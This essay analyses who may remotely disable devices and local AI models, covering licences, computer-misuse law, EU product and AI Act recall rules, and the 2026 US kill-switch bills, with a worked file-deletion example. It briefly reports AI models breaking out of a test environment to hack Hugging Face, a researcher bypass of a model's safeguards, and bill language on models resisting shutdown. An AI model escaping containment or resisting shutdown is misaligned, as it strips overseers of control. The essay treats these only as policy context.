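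One chip in a data centre may serve many customers in a day, and the cloud company can already cut off one customer without stopping the others. Withholding the chip's licence would be useful only if the company refused to act or had lost control of the chip. The case for a licence is therefore strongest for stolen and smuggled chips, because the authority can identify them by number and would interrupt little lawful work by disabling them. But someone may have bought a smuggled chip in good faith and be using it in a hospital.

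## Who may disable a device or a local model, and on what grounds

No single law determines who may disable a device after its sale, and on what grounds, even when the owner is a hospital that didn't know the chip it bought was smuggled. A vendor may rely on a contract the owner accepted or on a duty to deal with a dangerous product, while a government needs a statute or a court's permission. Most existing law concerns products, and legislators have only recently begun to write rules for AI models.

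### What the owner has agreed to

Vendors usually cite the software licence as their grounds for disabling a product. Someone who buys a thermostat owns the hardware, but the vendor keeps the copyright in the software and permits its use on certain terms. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a US appeals court held that a customer only licenses a program if the vendor calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable limits on use. Almost any vendor can draft terms that meet those conditions.

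A software licence is a weak basis for disabling a device. If a thermostat's owner breaks the licence terms, the vendor may be able to end the licence and sue, but that doesn't necessarily give it the right to shut off the heating remotely. Few buyers read the terms, and someone who objects after installing the thermostat has little choice. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (1993) lists as potentially unfair a term that lets a seller change a product's characteristics without a valid reason.

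Licences for open-weight models vary widely. Apache 2.0, a common one, gives users an irrevocable copyright permission as long as they follow its conditions, so a developer that regrets a release can't just cancel that permission. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reserves the right to restrict use that breaks its rules, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. But nobody has a connection to the downloaded copies, so that right has very little practical effect. A browser maker, by contrast, may have a working connection to every copy but only vague terms to justify using it.

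### When an update counts as computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending code or a command. Damage includes making data or a program unavailable, so the ban covers a disabling update unless the owner authorised it. A private claimant generally has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, though several people's losses can count together. The Act rules out claims over negligently designed software, so it is more useful against a vendor that meant to disable a product than against one that did so by mistake.

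Most of these disputes are about whether owners consented to the change. In 2007, an Apple update disabled some iPhones that their owners had unlocked to use with other carriers. A federal court in California rejected the owners' computer-misuse claim in 2010 because they had installed the update voluntarily. The same court later let a similar claim over the iPhone slowdown go forward. Those owners had agreed to an update but argued that they hadn't agreed to a slower phone. Apple settled the case before trial. Apple's 2010 defence would be weaker for an update that installs itself, as Google's Pixel updates did.

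A government can get permission from a court instead of the owner. In April 2021, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted web shells, small programs that give attackers access, from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. A court in Texas had issued a warrant for the deletions. The FBI didn't ask the owners first but tried to notify them afterwards. The owners still had to fix the flaw that had let the attackers in.

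That warrant is probably the closest precedent for a government that wants to delete an AI model from people's computers. But it was much easier to justify, because no owner wanted a web shell. The country doctor chose the model and uses it every day, so would have good reason to contest a deletion.

### Disabling software to enforce a contract

In law, self-help means enforcing a right without going to court, as a lender does when it repossesses a car. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law on software contracts for US states to adopt, tried to limit electronic self-help. Wiggin and Dana's *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* describes this as a major point of contention in the drafting.

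Under the 1999 version of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a software vendor could disable a program after a customer broke the contract only if the customer had separately agreed to a term allowing it. The vendor had to give 15 days' notice, explain the alleged breach and name a person the customer could contact. Even then, it couldn't go ahead if it had reason to know that disabling the program would seriously harm public health or safety. The drafters banned the practice in mass-market transactions in 2000 and in all transactions in 2002.

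UCITA had little direct effect because only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, but its original conditions are still useful for judging whether a company should disable a product over an unpaid debt. A car lender that blocks the ignition a few days after a missed payment, without checking whether the driver is on the way to a hospital, would not meet most of those conditions.

UCITA restricted push commands sent over a breach, but a separate section let a vendor build in a limit that prevented use after an agreed term ended, an arrangement close to a lease. A vendor could exploit this difference by selling permission for 30 days at a time and declining to renew it for a customer it was in dispute with. The customer would still lose the software, so a fair rule has to cover a vendor's reasons for not renewing as well as its reasons for sending a command.

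### European rules on dangerous and altered products

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires a manufacturer that considers its product dangerous to act immediately, if necessary by recalling it, and to inform consumers. In a recall, the manufacturer must normally let consumers choose between at least two of a repair, a replacement and a refund. The recall notice can't play down the danger with words such as "precautionary" or "in rare situations". Google's announcement for the Pixel 4a mentioned battery stability but not overheating, which is the kind of wording this rule is meant to prevent.

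The Digital Content Directive (2019) covers changes to apps, films and online services that a trader supplies over a period of time. The trader may make changes beyond those needed to keep the product as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra and the trader clearly notifies the consumer. If a change makes the product noticeably worse, the consumer can generally end the contract within 30 days, unless the trader lets them keep the old version.

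The Digital Content Directive has a rule on changes, but software built into a device falls under a separate directive on the sale of goods, which has no such rule. Someone who owns a smart hub may therefore have less protection against a harmful update than someone who subscribes to a music app. The Digital Content Directive also excludes most free open-source software, so it often doesn't cover a downloaded model.

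### Who should control a product after its sale

In *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, Crootof (2018) worried that vendors had gained the power to cause physical harm by disabling products remotely, without a matching responsibility for that harm. An alarm system or an implanted medical device, for example, could suddenly stop working. Crootof argued that existing law provides little government oversight and gives people injured this way few routes of recourse.

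Crootof's *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* describes how courts and legislatures have responded to earlier technologies by creating new kinds of liability, such as the rules on unusually dangerous activities. Crootof's remedies include new product liability rules, fiduciary duties that would require a vendor to look after its customer's interests as a trustee does, and a broader view of causation. Suppose a lender disables a car, and a sick child reaches hospital too late and dies. The lender could argue that the illness caused the death, but under a broader view a court could ask whether the lender should have foreseen that somebody would need the car urgently.

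Jonathan Zittrain was more worried about governments. *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (Zittrain, 2008) called products that stay connected to their makers "tethered appliances". People buy them partly because they are safer than computers that run any program. But once a maker can change a product in somebody's home, a court or regulator can order the maker to do so. One of Zittrain's main examples was the order for EchoStar to disable its customers' video recorders. Without the connection, the company would have paid damages for infringing TiVo's patent, and the recorders already sold would have kept working.

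In *The End of Ownership* (2016), Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz objected to the loss of ownership itself. When a shop sells a paper book, copyright law lets the buyer keep it, lend it or sell it without asking the publisher. Lawyers call this exhaustion, because the sale uses up the publisher's control over that copy. Perzanowski and Schultz argued that licences and built-in software restore that control, often without buyers realising. Amazon's deletion of Kindle books fits their argument well. If a shop had sold paper copies that infringed a publisher's rights, the publisher couldn't have sent someone to collect them from buyers' homes.

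Their argument is less persuasive when a product endangers people other than its owner, but it still requires the vendor to show that the danger exists and that the remedy fits it.

#### Whether a vendor can have a duty to disable

A vendor that can stop a danger may also be at fault if it does nothing, though US courts have been cautious about this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the case law, recognises a duty to warn after a sale if the danger is serious enough and the seller can identify and reach the users. It recognises no general duty to recall, and a seller is liable over a recall only if it ignores a specific government order to recall the product, or starts a recall and carries it out carelessly.

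One reason for that caution is that a recall costs much more than a remote command. In *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014), Bryant Walker Smith argued that a seller's obligations could grow as it gains more information about, access to, and control over its products. By this reasoning, Samsung had a stronger duty to act on the Note 7, which it could reach remotely, than a manufacturer would have to act on a faulty toaster it couldn't reach.

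The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect appears after the sale because of a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer cannot use the timing as a defence. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

In a single recall, a vendor could face claims from an owner whose disabled phone couldn't call an ambulance and from a person whose neighbour's phone was left working and caught fire. A fixed rule for or against disabling would handle one of these cases badly. Courts would do better to ask whether the vendor acted reasonably, given how likely and how serious each harm was.

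Under the same duty, a developer that keeps a connection to every copy of a local model may be liable for not using that connection, whereas a developer that publishes the weights has no control left to exercise. If liability depended only on control after release, developers would have an incentive to give up that control. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to be held responsible mainly for the decision to publish it, including how well the developer tested it first.

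### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, remotely disabling an AI system is a form of recall. The definition of a recall in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* includes any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety parts of machinery, have a duty to act. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the EU's AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell distributors and, where relevant, the organisations that use the system. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

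These duties aren't in force yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Both dates are later than in the original Act. The 2026 regulation amending the Act also narrows the meaning of "safety component" because, according to the European Union, the original wording risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

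The doctor's model isn't a high-risk system merely because a doctor uses it to summarise letters. If a company builds the same weights into a medical device that recommends doses, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to correct or disable the device when it is faulty. Article 20 doesn't place that duty on the developer of the underlying model, and it doesn't require a provider to build a remote off switch. The Act calls for a stop button or something similar in high-risk systems, but this is for the person overseeing the system on the spot.

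The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict the supply of such a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

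It is less clear what recalling an open-weight model would involve, because the Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. The Commission could presumably make a developer take down its own downloads and publish a warning. It could also fine the developer for refusing, but the developer would still have no connection to the doctor's laptop.

### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047 was the first prominent American bill to require an off switch for AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

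The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, along with any copies of the model or versions derived from it that the developer controlled. Open-source developers had feared that an earlier draft would make them responsible for copies they couldn't reach, which would in effect have banned them from publishing large models. Under the final definition, a developer could have met the requirement while thousands of downloaded copies kept running.

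The bill could have allowed some of those copies to be shut down in data centres, because it also required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain big customers used to train or operate models. That would have covered someone who rented enough computing power to train a model of this size, but not someone running a copy on a laptop. California's next major AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, has no shutdown requirement.

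### The American bills of 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model and another of the company's GPT models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on shutting down AI models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that offer a model through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. The model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off particular users and shut it down completely.

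The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". These incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The response would have to be proportionate, and when setting the rules the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, removing one capability or returning to an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the weights so that a shutdown could be undone.

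Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Users would be notified where practicable, but they couldn't appeal under the bill. A user such as a hospital might lose more from a shutdown than the company would.

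A company that only publishes weights for download probably falls outside this bill. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) quotes Lieu citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" as the reason for urgency. The bill might still cover some local models. A phone maker that lets other companies' apps call its built-in model offers a programmatic interface, so the bill could apply if the model cost enough and earned enough.

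The bill is harder to apply to a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. A strict reading of "shut down such technology" would require the company to have an ability it gave up when it published the weights. The department would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so a future rule could discourage open releases without explicitly banning them.

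The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is more explicit about publication. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy, and it gives releasing the weights as an example of a change that may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or its deployment, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop the developer from offering further downloads, but it wouldn't bind the doctor, who hasn't trained a frontier model.

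*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would almost immediately let the Secretary of Commerce block a release and issue emergency halting orders, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

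Hashim and colleagues describe the bills' powers as controls on developers and releases, and don't mention taking back copies that users already have. None of the bills was law in early December. The Chip Security Act wouldn't cover users' copies either, because it is about finding exported data-centre chips. The American bills would therefore mostly affect a local model before it is published.

### Whether local models should have an off switch

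A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to publish its weights. An off switch would make publication partly reversible. It might also make cautious developers more willing to let people run good models at home, since a mistake would no longer be permanent.

Another reason to want a remote off switch is that copies of a model are identical. If a fault depends on something that happens everywhere at once, such as a particular date, all the copies may fail together. Batteries from one factory, by contrast, differ slightly, so they fail one at a time, and each fire gives the vendor some warning about the rest.

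Opponents worry that a vendor that can disable a model for giving dangerous medical advice can just as easily disable it for giving answers a government dislikes. Browsers and operating systems come from a handful of companies, so a government would need to pressure only a few of them. The user might never find out why the model stopped working.

A government restriction on AI models has already cut off far more people than intended. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reported that Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. A hospital abroad that depended on one of those models would have suddenly lost access because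 of a foreign government's decision, but it could have kept using a local copy that had no remote off switch.

This is part of the appeal of open-weight models outside the countries that make them. In the United States, the worry is instead about foreign models, because some of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Masnick (2026), in *ai safety*, reported that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models and that most of the AI industry opposed this in a letter organised by Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since it sells chips to people who run such models, but a switch that the US government could use against Chinese models would also worry users of American ones.

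Supporters and opponents can both overestimate what a remote off switch would do. Like a recall, it would work best against accidental faults and least well against someone planning an attack. Planned attacks are the danger that best justifies overriding people's wishes, so this limitation weakens the case for building a switch into every model.

If legislators want a shutdown switch anyway, they could make each order expire after a set period, such as 14 days, unless a court renews it. Officials would then have to keep justifying the order. This wouldn't prevent a bad order, but it would keep one from lasting indefinitely after the emergency ended.

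### A local model that deletes files

Suppose 200,000 people use an app with a local model that tidies their documents. Each copy does 10 tasks a day. When the disk is nearly full and two folders have the same name, the model sometimes deletes both of them permanently. This happens in one task in a million:

200,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2 users who lose files each day

The vendor needs 10 days to write and test a patch. Disabling the model until then would save about 20 people from losing files, but it would also take the app away from 200,000 people. That is 2 million days of lost use, or 100,000 for each loss prevented, which is hard to justify even though a lost folder might hold someone's only wedding photographs.

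If the fault occurred in one task in a thousand, 2,000 people would lose files every day. The same shutdown would then take away only 100 days of use for each loss it prevented, so disabling the model at once would be reasonable.

In either case, the vendor would do better to leave the model running and change the app so that it moves files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. Users lose some disk space, but they can recover anything the model removes by mistake. The change is still forced on users, but it is much easier to defend than a shutdown because it takes away only the dangerous function.

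#### How sure the vendor has to be

One complaint doesn't prove much, because the user may have deleted the folder by accident. If the vendor can identify the trigger, it can recreate the situation and settle the matter in an afternoon. Otherwise, it would need a very large test. If *n* tasks produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n* with 95 percent confidence. To show that a patch had cut the rate below one in a million, the vendor would have to run about 3 million tasks without a loss.

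A warning needs less evidence than a shutdown, because a mistaken warning does little harm. But it should be worded carefully, because an exact description of the trigger would let someone send people a set of folders designed to make the model delete their files. If that happened, the failures would no longer be rare accidents, and the case for a forced patch would be much stronger.

#### Whose files are at risk

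Someone who refuses the patch mostly endangers their own files, so their wishes should count for more than those of someone who kept a Note 7. A programmer who keeps daily backups and relies on the current model's exact behaviour might reasonably prefer to wait before installing it.

The doctor's laptop holds patients' records. The patients haven't agreed to the risk and probably don't know about it, so the doctor shouldn't be able to refuse the patch indefinitely. In a hospital, the administrator would be the right person to decide, and could install the patch on every computer when nobody was in the middle of a consultation.

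| Measure | When the harm justifies it | Evidence needed | Consent | How to undo it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | There is a real chance of lost files | One credible report | The user decides what to do | Publish a correction | A way to report that the warning is wrong |
| Optional patch | Losses are rare and fall mainly on the person who refuses | The vendor has reproduced the fault and tested the fix | The user chooses to install it | Return to the old version | Hardly needed |
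| Forced patch | Losses are common, affect other people's data, or come from an attack | The same, with a staged release | Clear terms and advance notice, unless attackers are already using the fault | The vendor keeps the old version available | An exemption for users who can show a good reason |
| Full disablement | Serious losses are mounting and no narrower measure stops them | Confirmed losses, and a failed attempt at a narrower fix or no time for one | The vendor or an authority may override a refusal | The vendor keeps the weights and can restore each copy | Review within days by someone outside the company |

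At two losses a day, the vendor should warn users, switch to the holding folder immediately and offer the patch when it is ready. After a few weeks, it can force the patch on anyone who hasn't responded, since silence usually means they didn't see the message, but not on anyone who has refused.

Nobody would have much reason to intervene under the new AI laws. A document organiser isn't normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. Even if the AI Kill Switch Act covered the model and each loss were worth $5,000, the damage would total $10,000 a day and take more than 27 years to reach $100 million. The government might describe the deletions as a model pursuing an unintended goal, but confusing two folders looks more like an ordinary bug. The vendor would have to justify its actions under its contract and consumer law. In the EU, a user who lost private files could also claim under the Product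 Liability Directive if the app had reached the market after 9 December 2026.

If other people have downloaded the same weights and run them in an independent program, the developer can't install the patch for them and, under a licence like Apache 2.0, has no right to demand that they stop. With a fault this rare, an operating system that scans for the old file should show a warning that the user can dismiss rather than silently block the model, because a block would also stop people who never let the model touch their files. A user who wants to keep the old model can make it much safer by denying it permission to delete anything.
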